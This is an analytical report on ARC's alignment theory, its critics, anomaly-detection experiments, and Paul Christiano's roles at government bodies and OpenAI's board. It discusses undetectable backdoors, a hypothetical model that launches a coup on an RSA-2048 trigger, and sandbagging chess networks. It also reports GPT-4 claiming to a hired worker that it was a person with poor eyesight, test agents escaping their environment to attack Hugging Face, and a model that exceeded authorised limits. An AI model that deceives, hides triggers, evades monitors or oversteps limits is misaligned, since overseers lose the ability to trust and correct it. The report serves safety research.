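Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists five ingredients for the plan: estimators, a way to turn structure into advice, a way to handle real data, something to align the model to and, optionally, mechanistic anomaly detection. The estimators are the most advanced. Winer would like academics to extend the work to other architectures they know well, with one person taking transformers and another Turing machines. ARC still learns something important from each new case, which suggests that it doesn't yet have a general recipe.

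Wu and colleagues proved a theorem about the average over random weights as networks get wider, but a developer has one network of a fixed width, with weights set by training.

Even if the matching sampling principle (MSP) held for trained networks, it would not be enough to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer can run the network N times, and the catastrophe has a probability p below 1/N. The variance of a single yes-or-no output is about p, so the principle allows a mean squared error of about p/N. An estimator that ignored the network and always answered zero would have a smaller squared error, p², so it would satisfy the principle without providing any information about the risk.

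ARC therefore needs its estimators to do far better than sampling on trained networks. Christiano's definition of success includes using the estimates to answer questions that sampling can't, but that would be straightforward for someone who understood the network. The rare-event experiment on random networks is some evidence that this is possible.

The estimator also has to work on a network that has learned to hide something. A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but analysing neurons one at a time would fail because deception can come from how they interact. Winer's rough idea is to break the network into pieces that are both simple and independent, at least as far as a clever gambler with limited computing power could tell. Many of ARC's algorithms already add up terms of this kind.

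### Why someone has to watch the training run

Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading the code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. In principle, someone could do this to a neural network. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a person who controls training can plant a backdoor in certain simple networks, and that no efficient inspection of the finished weights will find it.

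Ordinary training probably doesn't scramble a network this way, but ARC can't assume so because its method has to work in the worst case. ARC's answer is to record each mechanism as training builds it. Winer believes probes can't withstand an adversarial model without such a record.

He is much less sure what the record should contain. His best guess draws on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. By this measure, a million coin flips are far more complex than a million zeros, because no program much shorter than the flips themselves can produce them. But the only important thing about the flips is that they're random, so researchers use a second measure, sophistication, which roughly counts only the structured part of a string.

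Winer's example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing network, which learned by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce the network exactly, but running it would take as long as the original training. He suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, starting with this one, each longer and faster than the last. The idea looks less attractive for a language model, because a program that reproduced the model would also have to contain or generate an enormous amount of text.

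Winer calls many of ARC's thoughts on this ingredient half-baked, which he blames on ARC not fully understanding even one non-trivial problem of this type. He writes that finding good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be a huge red flag. Two of the plan's four steps depend on this ingredient, so this is a bigger gap than the difference in size.

### Sampling the world but not the model

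ARC's theorem assumes inputs drawn from a bell curve. What people type into a chatbot follows no known formula, and nobody can deduce from the model's weights how often they will ask for homework help. Winer accepts that ARC has to learn about the inputs from samples, and he would reserve deduction for the model. His reason is that gradient descent has heavily optimised the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the inputs to do so.

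In the simplest case, the inputs come from a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0. A developer with T examples could run them all through a ReLU and average the outputs, which gives a mean squared error of 0.341/T. The developer could instead use the examples to estimate the mean, then calculate the ReLU's average output for a bell curve with that mean. This reduces the error to about 0.25/T. If the developer wants to know how often an input exceeds 3, the same approach reduces the squared error nearly 70-fold compared with counting the examples that exceed 3.

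These gains depend on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve. If the real distribution had heavier tails, the calculation would give the wrong answer however many examples the developer collected. ARC needs a realistic starting assumption about text, and Winer says ARC has spent very little time on such problems, though it now sees them as bounded technical questions. His distinction between the model and nature is also less clear for a public chatbot, because some users write prompts to make it misbehave.

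### Something to align the model to

Before a developer can train against an estimate, ARC needs a mathematically defined function to estimate, one that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. The function can be far too slow for everyday use, because the estimator only has to predict its average value. Winer considers defining this function the most neglected part of the agenda and doesn't expect to be able to test ideas for it for years.

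The version he finds most plausible is an AI that helps users stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their better-informed future selves. Developers would have to reward the AI for making the world better in users' eventual judgment, without also rewarding it for manipulating that judgment.

Avoiding catastrophe is a narrower goal. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC's tools would never report that a model is trying to take over. But someone could use them to estimate how likely an incident is to look horribly wrong to people who investigated it, and that estimate should rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins. This would fail if the model could also deceive the investigators. Christiano then suggests asking what people would find if they first shut down all the AI systems, though he admits that this is still far from bulletproof.

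### Spending a limited explanation budget

David Matolcsi worked on the theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical that the full plan could work. He later published three posts about the obstacles, with ARC's support. His main concern was that ARC had almost nothing on paper for the algorithms it needed, but he also made specific objections.

The one that worried him most concerns what an explanation should leave unexplained. GPT-2 tends to follow "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie in American politics, not in the network, so an explanation of the network has to include this as an unexplained fact. But if it can also include as an unexplained fact that the model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to, it will miss deception altogether.

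When Matolcsi was at ARC, it planned to run an automated search for explanations alongside training, with a budget set as a percentage of the training compute. A loss function would determine which parts of the model's behaviour most needed explaining. He imagined a model that knows apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A search rewarded for deeper explanations might exhaust its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never used, before it reached any deceptive behaviour.

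Mark Xu replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. By reducing the loss, gradient descent finds a workable balance between memorising facts, such as Obama's name, and finding common rules, such as the one behind falling apples and falling pears, without being told which to do in each case. Xu hoped that a search for explanations could do the same by treating as brute facts only what the model had memorised in training. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, because training favours simple patterns that predict well, and a scheming model might be one of them. An explanation has to expose the scheming even if doing so doesn't help account for the model's performance.

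Jacob Hilton first defended the more limited goal of developing a formal framework for heuristic arguments that ARC could convincingly apply to neural networks. After discussing it with others, he agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic alignment application could avoid the question of brute facts, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data. He still thought it would be easier to first work out what an explanation is.

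After returning to ARC in 2026, Christiano replied that the plan no longer requires choosing what to explain. ARC used to imagine an estimator G(X | π), which estimates a quantity X with the help of an explanation π. It now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the computing budget. π can be empty for a random network, but for a trained network with a trillion parameters it would have roughly a trillion parameters too and would capture all the structure that training added. One such π should be enough for typical questions about the network, though a very specific question might need extra advice about as long as the question. The estimator would handle unstructured details by computing for longer.

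Under this plan, ARC would explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. It had once considered treating "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact about a chess-playing network. Now it wants to deduce how much losing the queen reduces the network's chance of winning, more accurately than playing out games would. ARC would accept brute facts only about the data, and would prefer the simplest ones that account for it. It could accept that "Obama" follows "Barack", but not that "the model always behaves nicely", because that is about as complicated as the model.

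This removes the choice that Matolcsi objected to, at least in theory. In the earlier circuit with ten relevant input bits, for example, nobody would have to rank the patternless outputs by importance.

But someone still has to find π. A search with limited time may stop after recording 95% of the structure, and the deception may be in the other 5%. Christiano's answer works only if finding the whole explanation takes about as much compute as training the model. He calls this the much riskier of ARC's two main bets. The 432-parameter network is a small test of it. The network's inputs are lists of numbers, so an explanation doesn't have to account for brute facts about the world. A full explanation should need only a few hundred numbers, but ARC still hasn't found one. Christiano also concedes that researchers would still have some choice about which facts about the data to model, and he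 would try to cover at least those the AI could have learned.

His reply is still an advance, because it turns a philosophical dispute into a question that small networks can answer.

### The right result for the wrong reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the diamond in the vault. Researchers would collect many cases in which the diamond really was safe and find an explanation for why the cameras showed it. When the cameras later showed a diamond, a program would check whether that explanation still applied. It shouldn't apply if a thief had put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens.

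In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu described how this might catch a betrayal before it happened. The developer wouldn't need to know in advance what bad behaviour would look like, only whether the model was still reasoning as it had in training. Winer thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking. But he can't explain even roughly how it would work, doubts that anyone else at ARC can, and says work on it has mostly been set aside for now.

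Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI shoots them down with its own nanobots, although the training examples never included any. Because the diamond is safe for a new reason, a strict detector would raise a false alarm, but a looser one might also fail to flag the fake picture. Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that false alarms would happen, but expected them only in fairly outlandish situations. He feared that even a slightly unfamiliar drill would cause one.

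A loose detector could also miss scheming, because a schemer in one sense always acts for the usual reason. It behaves well in training and later betrays its developer, both to gain power.

ARC often worked on a simpler case, safe distillation, in which a slow but trustworthy model defines the right answers. A faster model has learned to give the same answers, and an anomaly is any case where its answer differs. The detector has to catch anomalies without running the slow model. Matolcsi thinks even this is hopeless in the worst case. For example, the slow model might choose chess moves by searching every possible continuation, while the fast one might be a neural network. He can't imagine matching up their calculations well enough to tell when the network is losing on purpose.

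In Christiano's 2026 account of chess, ARC would estimate from a network's weights how likely it is to win a particular game. The estimate should be lower when the network isn't trying to win. But Christiano expects a strong chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for hard cases in number theory. One test for whether n is prime is to raise another number to the power n − 1, divide by n, and check that the remainder is 1. Every prime passes for any number it doesn't divide. The composite number 561 (3 × 11 × 17) also passes for every number that shares no factor with it. It is one of the Carmichael numbers, which pass for a different reason from primes. Mathematicians had to invent better tests to separate the two. ARC needs a program that can find such a distinction in an unfamiliar network without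 a mathematician's help.

ARC has one idea for separating tampering from harmless novelty: half-finished tampering looks inconsistent. If researchers delete some of the actions in a plan to fake two cameras, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. Deleting half of an honest plan might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. A plan with 20 actions has about a million subsets, though a good search might avoid checking them all. The idea also fails if a thief is tampering with the cameras. An honest AI that defends both would look like it was tampering, because deleting half its actions would leave one camera exposed. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no answer to this.

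He does think the experiment is promising even without the theory. Researchers can already delete parts of a model's input or add noise to its activations, and see whether the model reveals anything it was hiding.

### Experiments on quirky language models

Researchers outside ARC have built simpler anomaly detectors and tested them on language models. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used twelve datasets to fine-tune models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A detector that looked for unusual internal activity flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95, which means it would give a random untruthful case a higher anomaly score than a random normal case 95% of the time.

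This would work less well in practice than it sounds. If the scores for normal and bad answers follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector this good catches half of the bad answers when the developer sets it to flag 1% of the normal ones. If one answer in a million is dangerous, it raises about 20,000 false alarms for every dangerous answer it catches.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that used many different internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the technique may be useful where the stakes are low, but high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

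In 2023, Redwood Research tested a problem closer to the faked footage. It built four text datasets in which a model predicts several measurements, and a detector has to decide whether good measurements reflect a good outcome or tampering. Redwood's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left clear room for improvement.

These detectors look for statistically unusual activity, and none uses the kind of explanation ARC wants. Their mixed results therefore don't refute ARC's proposal, but they do show that the false alarms Matolcsi worried about are already a practical problem, even when researchers planted the misbehaviour and know where it is.

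### A model that waits for a rare trigger

Matolcsi's third post, *Low probability estimation*, has the same title as Hilton's talk but is much more pessimistic. He imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Multiplying the three probabilities would give the chance of such a prompt only if the properties were independent, but unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others. That correlation would be a fact about people, so even a perfect analysis of the model might not reveal it.

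ARC usually replied that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. A model waiting for a signal presumably has some idea how likely the signal is. Matolcsi spent a year trying to understand what ARC meant by "what the model knows". He points out that if it means a probability the model uses in its own planning, extracting it is the ELK problem again.

His hardest case comes from Christiano. In it, a model behaves perfectly until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. Nobody can factor the number yet, so testers can't include the trigger in a test. Once someone does, the model can check the factors with a single multiplication and launch a coup.

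In his talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton explains why an estimator might still help with hidden triggers. A tester who relies on samples has to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour, and cryptography can make this practically impossible. With a good estimator, the tester may only need to find a distribution in which the trigger has a non-trivial probability. Hilton also hopes that a method that analyses the weights could find the branch of the computation that the trigger activates, so that developers could remove it.

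RSA-2048 is a counterexample to the first of these hopes. A random number of the right length has roughly a 2 in 10^308 chance of being one of the two factors. The arithmetic that developers use for training would round that to zero. They could train on the logarithm of the probability instead, but the estimator would then have to distinguish 10^-308 from 10^-400. Christiano's allowance for extra advice doesn't help much, because the obvious advice for this question is the factors themselves.

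It is still possible to find the branch in the weights, because the network has to contain a program that checks a multiplication before anyone knows the answer. But this relies on recording structure during training, which is the part of ARC's plan that has no worked example. Matolcsi writes that ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need either anomaly detection or a more sophisticated kind of estimation. Hilton said that one of the objections that worried him most was that signals could get lost in the noise, but that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve these objections.

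Matolcsi is more hopeful about using rough estimates as a training signal. One program would look for kinds of input where the estimated risk is high, and training would push the risk down. He thinks researchers could try this with radically simpler tools than ARC has in mind.

### What a developer would need before adopting it

A developer would have to run ARC's software during training before anyone knew whether it would help. Companies often build several products on one pretrained model. If the developer was still using a two-year-old base model when ARC finished its method, nobody would have recorded how the model's mechanisms formed. Matolcsi's impression was that ARC thought this could be fatal, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. A developer could keep the option of using ARC's method later by saving frequent snapshots of the weights and the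 order of the training data, although the snapshots might be too far apart to capture what ARC needs.

The alignment tax would also have to be low enough for developers to accept. If a developer had strong reasons to fear a model, it might accept the 100% tax that ARC's training version of the MSP allows. For an ordinary product, it would want a method with a much lower tax, such as producing estimates for a few specific failures at the end of training.

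Someone would also have to make the algorithms fast on thousands of processors without slowing down the run. Five full-time researchers can't do this alone. *Returning to ARC* advertises for an automation lead, whose job includes securing access to models and computing power, but the developer would have to do most of the engineering.

The hardest condition to meet is a clear gain over current methods. Christiano says most alignment research tries to influence how models generalise, prevent malicious behaviour, or detect misalignment. ARC's method is supposed to keep working even if capable models turn to training-gaming however developers adjust their training. A developer can't measure that advantage on a model that existing tests still work on. But it could plant rare triggers in small models, hide them from ARC, and give ARC's estimator and the developer's own testers the same amount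 of compute. If the estimator found triggers that the testers missed, the developer's staff would have a reason to try it on a larger model.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs, which is one possible opening for theory teams. A safety case written before a run can't include an estimate from the weights, because they don't exist yet. The developer could instead promise to record structure during the run and to stop if an estimate crossed some limit, and could support this plan with results on smaller models. The requirement would therefore give developers a reason to fund such results. It would also move the discussion earlier, to when ARC needs access. But developers could also meet the requirement with conventional tests and monitoring, and for now they would have little choice but to do so.

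OpenAI also reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. Reading what a model writes while it works on a problem takes little effort and requires no theory of neural networks. As this written reasoning becomes less informative, methods that examine the weights or activations become more valuable. Simple classifiers trained on activations will probably benefit first because developers can build them today. ARC would have an opportunity if models learned to evade those classifiers, particularly once developers started training against them.

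### Whether better explanations would also speed up capabilities

A reader commenting on Christiano's announcement that he was returning to ARC objected that the work is clearly dual-use. If researchers could find greatly compressed explanations of how an AI does something impressive, the reader argued, they could probably build a more efficient AI that does the same thing. Christiano replied to many other comments in the thread, but not to this one.

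The reader's objection, as stated, doesn't apply well to ARC's explanations. ARC expects the explanation π to be about as large as the network and doesn't expect anyone to be able to read it, so engineers might learn very little from it about how to design a smaller model.

The estimators may be a greater concern, because a method that estimated the loss of trained networks with less compute than sampling could also reduce the compute needed for ordinary training. ARC's one small training experiment fell slightly short of that, so this is a distant prospect. But ARC is trying to improve that kind of efficiency, and it publishes its algorithms.

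A cheaper way to train would also give developers a commercial reason to adopt ARC's work, much as customers' preferences did for RLHF. Developers could then use the estimators to improve performance without ever using them to estimate the risk of catastrophe. ARC could reduce this risk by publishing methods for rare, harmful outputs before methods for average loss, but it is working on average loss first because averages are easier.

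## Moving people into laboratories, government and oversight boards

ARC has no theorem that a developer could use on a frontier model today, but its founder, Paul Christiano, and its former evaluations team influence how developers test and release their models. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on debate with Christiano at OpenAI, has similarly moved into the British government. If members of a theory team can gain this kind of influence, a funder might have a reason to support the team even while doubting that its mathematics will work.

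| Date | Move | Formal powers | Did the theory go too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ARC's evaluations team tests GPT-4, then becomes METR | Reports its findings; no say over release | No |
| 2024 | Irving joins the UK AI Safety Institute | Directs research; can't block a release | Yes |
| April 2024 | Christiano joins the US AI Safety Institute | Designs and runs tests; advises on safeguards | No sign of it |
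| August 2026 | Christiano returns to ARC | Runs a team of five researchers | It was already there |
| September 2026 | Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation's board | Sits on a committee that can halt releases | No sign of it yet |

### ARC's evaluations team becomes METR

OpenAI let ARC's evaluations team test early versions of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The team wanted to know whether the model could operate without its developer by making money, copying itself to new servers and avoiding shutdown. They connected it to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then gave it tasks such as planning a phishing attack and hiring someone online. When one worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reported that the model was ineffective at replicating on its own.

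The team couldn't fine-tune the model and didn't get to test the final version, which might have done better. It also had no say in whether OpenAI released GPT-4.

None of this used ARC's theory. The evaluators set the model tasks and watched what it did, which is the kind of evidence ARC's theorists distrust. Christiano was the main link between the two projects. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* credits him with founding ARC and launching the evaluations work.

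ARC announced in September 2023 that its evaluations team would become a separate organisation, which was named METR that December. The team's 2023 proposal for frontier safety policies helped shape the voluntary policies in which developers commit to testing for dangerous capabilities before release. It was one influence among several, since OpenAI had already had GPT-4 tested, and leading developers' July 2023 commitments to the White House also included testing before release. METR could influence developers this quickly because it offered them something they could use on their existing models. ARC's theorists can't do that yet, so METR's success is weak evidence about their chances.

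METR's access grew in 2026. That July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

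METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, one of alignment and one of monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, the assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Outside groups usually have the least influence over training, so this is a considerable advance on what ARC's team could do in 2023.

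It is still less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations really seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

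In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms of the same agreements fall short of the promise. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The public therefore has a reasonable chance of learning that Apollo has found a problem, but may not learn what the problem is.

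Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI may be the most useful precedent for a theory team. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to analyse models during training runs, so OpenAI is evidently willing to let outsiders look inside a model in training. ARC would need similar access to record structure as it forms. But Goodfire brings tools that OpenAI can use for debugging now, and its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. ARC would be offering a method that may not work for years.

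### Employees have more access and less protection

Researchers who take a job at a developer can see more than any assessor, but the developer can dismiss them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Wang had led a team at the UK institute before co-leading OpenAI's work on safety cases. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

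Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety committees. They said they did not believe their dealings with outside groups had gone beyond what their jobs allowed. They also said OpenAI was still working out its rules on such contact during the investigation. They asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with external safety organisations, and worried that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR.

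OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, which cites CNBC. It also said it agreed with the letter's central point about keeping frontier models monitorable. A month later it signed the agreement with METR, so their worst fears did not come true. It is not clear from public accounts why OpenAI dismissed them, but the company lost three people who knew how to work with outside groups, and their colleagues may now be more cautious about doing so.

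### Irving took debate into government

Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024 and is now its chief scientist. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and can't stop them from releasing one. It also does theoretical research, which makes Irving's move different from that of ARC's evaluators. He kept working on debate there and, with Brown-Cohen and others, designed the prover-estimator protocol of 2025.

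In 2025, Irving and colleagues at the institute also sketched a safety case based on debate. They imagined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might quietly sabotage the work. Their argument for trusting the agent rests on four claims: it has learned to play the debate game well, playing the game well makes it mostly honest, it stays honest once in use, and the company uses it in a way that tolerates occasional errors.

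Debate theory mainly supports the second claim. A developer could check the first by experiment and would have to arrange the fourth itself. The third may require the developer to keep training the agent while it is in use. Dividing the argument into these claims makes it easier to see what a theorem would add and what else the developer would need. A developer or regulator could also use the theory in this form, although nobody has yet completed such a case for a frontier model.

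Irving, one of debate's inventors, brought the method to the institute, which now also pays outside theorists to work on alignment. But the experiment that brought debate closest to a product took place at Google DeepMind, where Brown-Cohen still worked. Irving's move probably gave the theory more researchers and a clearer purpose. To use it in training, a developer still needed someone on its own staff who understood it.

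### Christiano at the US institute

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. On 16 April 2024 Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, named Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. The department said he would design and conduct tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that matter for national security, and contribute guidance on evaluations and safeguards. The post gave him no authority over what developers released.

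VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment because they feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism gives priority to the distant future. One source claimed that the agency had rushed him through the hiring process.

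The report relied on at least two anonymous sources and didn't say whether they worked at NIST. It described threats to resign but no actual resignations. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's tasks, including those on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. He also sympathised with the scientists, because NIST had always done carefully grounded measurement, whereas the institute was supposed to evaluate hypothetical risks.

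The staff's worry was legitimate even if the report exaggerated it. A standards agency depends on people trusting it to measure without prejudging the answer, and Christiano had publicly argued for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic. But almost anyone who knew how to test a frontier model in 2024 had worked for a developer, a safety group or both. If NIST had excluded everyone with strong views on the risks, it would have had very few candidates.

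In February 2025 the Trump administration was reportedly about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and Fortune (2025) judged that NIST's AI Safety Institute was effectively finished. The institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Christiano stayed on as a senior technical adviser.

By September 2025 CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year, in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI had also found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI fixed problems as a result of the partnership, so the institute had some effect on a product. But the company credited a team of security experts, and it is hard to say how much Christiano contributed.

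The official descriptions of his own work are vague. The OpenAI Foundation says he worked over two administrations on evaluating frontier models and on ways to reduce their risks. This is evaluation work, which fits the duties announced in 2024. Neither body mentions any use of ARC's estimators or explanations, which is unsurprising because none of these worked on a model that CAISI would test.

### Back to ARC, then onto OpenAI's board

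Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and said the research would be his main focus for six months. He was still working at CAISI one day a week. On 9 September, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group.

He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. He can vote at the Foundation but is a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described him as joining both boards.

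The committee has more formal power than a theory team could get by publishing a paper. Its powers come from the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee oversees safety and security in developing and deploying models. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its investors' profits.

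The same agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second Foundation director besides Kolter who did not also sit on the OpenAI Group board. Christiano's appointment appears to meet that requirement, about seven weeks before the deadline. So OpenAI needed to appoint someone, but it could have chosen a person less inclined to criticise it in public.

Christiano published his reasons the same day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He thought AI systems might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that this could lead to superintelligence before anyone could align it reliably. He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Taken literally, these figures imply that the risk rises to about 6% a year in the second and third years, though he warned that they only express roughly how big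 he thinks the problem is.

He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. Developers could improve their safeguards, slow down when necessary, share evidence about risk, and work towards common standards. His statement doesn't mention ARC's research. The omission makes sense if the danger could arrive within months, because a committee can delay a release next week, while ARC has no method ready to use.

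### What the committee can stop

The committee had used its authority before Christiano arrived. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, found this encouraging but pointed out that nobody outside knows why the committee asked for those delays.

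The group had more serious doubts about the committee's capacity. All its members are part-time, and there was no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It was also unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, more than three weeks before the company disclosed the attack, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped.

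This incident also exposes a possible gap in the committee's powers. The models involved were still in testing, so a power to halt releases would not have stopped them. Under the agreements, the committee also oversees development, and it might be able to demand that OpenAI pause a training run as a safeguard. But OpenAI has not explained publicly how far "safety and security" extends. This uncertainty matters for Christiano's argument because the rapid automation he fears would take place inside a company, possibly without a public release.

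Tyler Whitmer, a critic of the restructuring, argues in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that the committee has real power but its members may lack the will to use it. Christiano's appointment partly addresses this concern. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, praised his rigour, and the Foundation said it wanted people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. Christiano announced on his first day as a director that the company is not on track, which at least shows that he is willing to disagree.

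Outsiders can't easily tell what he has done since, because the committee doesn't publish its deliberations. In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* discusses the decision but doesn't credit Christiano. He had been on the board for less than three weeks at the time, and may have pressed for the decision, agreed with it or had nothing to do with it.

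California is apparently using Christiano's statement against the organisation he helps to govern, which he probably did not intend. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI Group and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes a warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control and attributes it to current and former employees. The wording is identical to a sentence in Christiano's statement. As a result, the company's lawyers may well advise other directors to say less.

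OpenAI disputes the suit. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that California was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

### The cost in research time

Christiano returned to ARC about 28 months after his government appointment. Without him in charge, ARC adopted the matching sampling principle as its goal in 2025 and published its theorem about random networks in May 2026. But the theorem builds on a method from a paper he co-wrote in 2022, so the team was still drawing on his earlier ideas. Nobody can say whether ARC would have moved faster if he had stayed.

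His present commitments are a more immediate problem. If he spends one day a week on CAISI and another on the committee, he has three left for ARC, where he is executive director. The committee might need much more than a day during an incident, particularly if it has no staff. Jacob Hilton remains in charge of research at ARC, and a chief of staff would take over most of the management. But ARC has only five full-time researchers and is trying to find out fairly soon whether its approach works, so it can't easily spare him.

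The trade may still be worthwhile for Christiano. He estimates that the danger over the next three years is large, and one informed vote on a committee that can halt releases could matter more than finishing a proof slightly sooner. A donor who gave to ARC to fund mathematics might disagree.

### Conflicts of interest

CAISI tests OpenAI's models, so Christiano could have been advising the government on a company he helps to oversee. The Foundation says he will recuse himself at CAISI from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. The second recusal is presumably needed because OpenAI would also benefit from an unfavourable evaluation of a competitor.

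This is a sensible way to handle the conflict, but it means that Christiano, whom the government hired in 2024 to design and conduct model evaluations, can no longer work on any. Expert evaluators are scarce, and OpenAI's committee has gained one while CAISI has lost most of what made him valuable to it.

The Foundation's announcement doesn't mention any recusal concerning ARC. ARC needs computing power and access to frontier models, which OpenAI could provide, and the Foundation gives grants. If ARC applied for a grant, Christiano would have an interest on both sides. He would have the same conflict if the committee asked OpenAI to try ARC's method. The request might be justified, but other researchers would have reason to wonder whether the committee had considered rival methods as carefully.

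For example, OpenAI could keep ARC's approach available by saving frequent snapshots of its models during training. Christiano understands better than most directors why this might be important, but he runs the organisation that most wants the snapshots. He could declare this conflict of interest and leave the decision to the rest of the committee, which could ask METR or Goodfire whether the snapshots would be useful to anyone else. If so, OpenAI would have a good reason to save them even if ARC's theory fails.

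METR has a similar problem. It depends on OpenAI for access to the systems it assesses, and an assessor who hopes to be invited back has some incentive to be lenient. OpenAI's protocol covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help with individuals' conflicts of interest, but the company still decides who gets access.

### Depending on one person

Most of these examples involve Christiano, who launched the project that became METR and held the posts at CAISI and OpenAI. Irving is the only separate case, and he and Christiano co-wrote the 2018 debate paper. Two careers this closely connected are not much evidence about what theory teams do in general.

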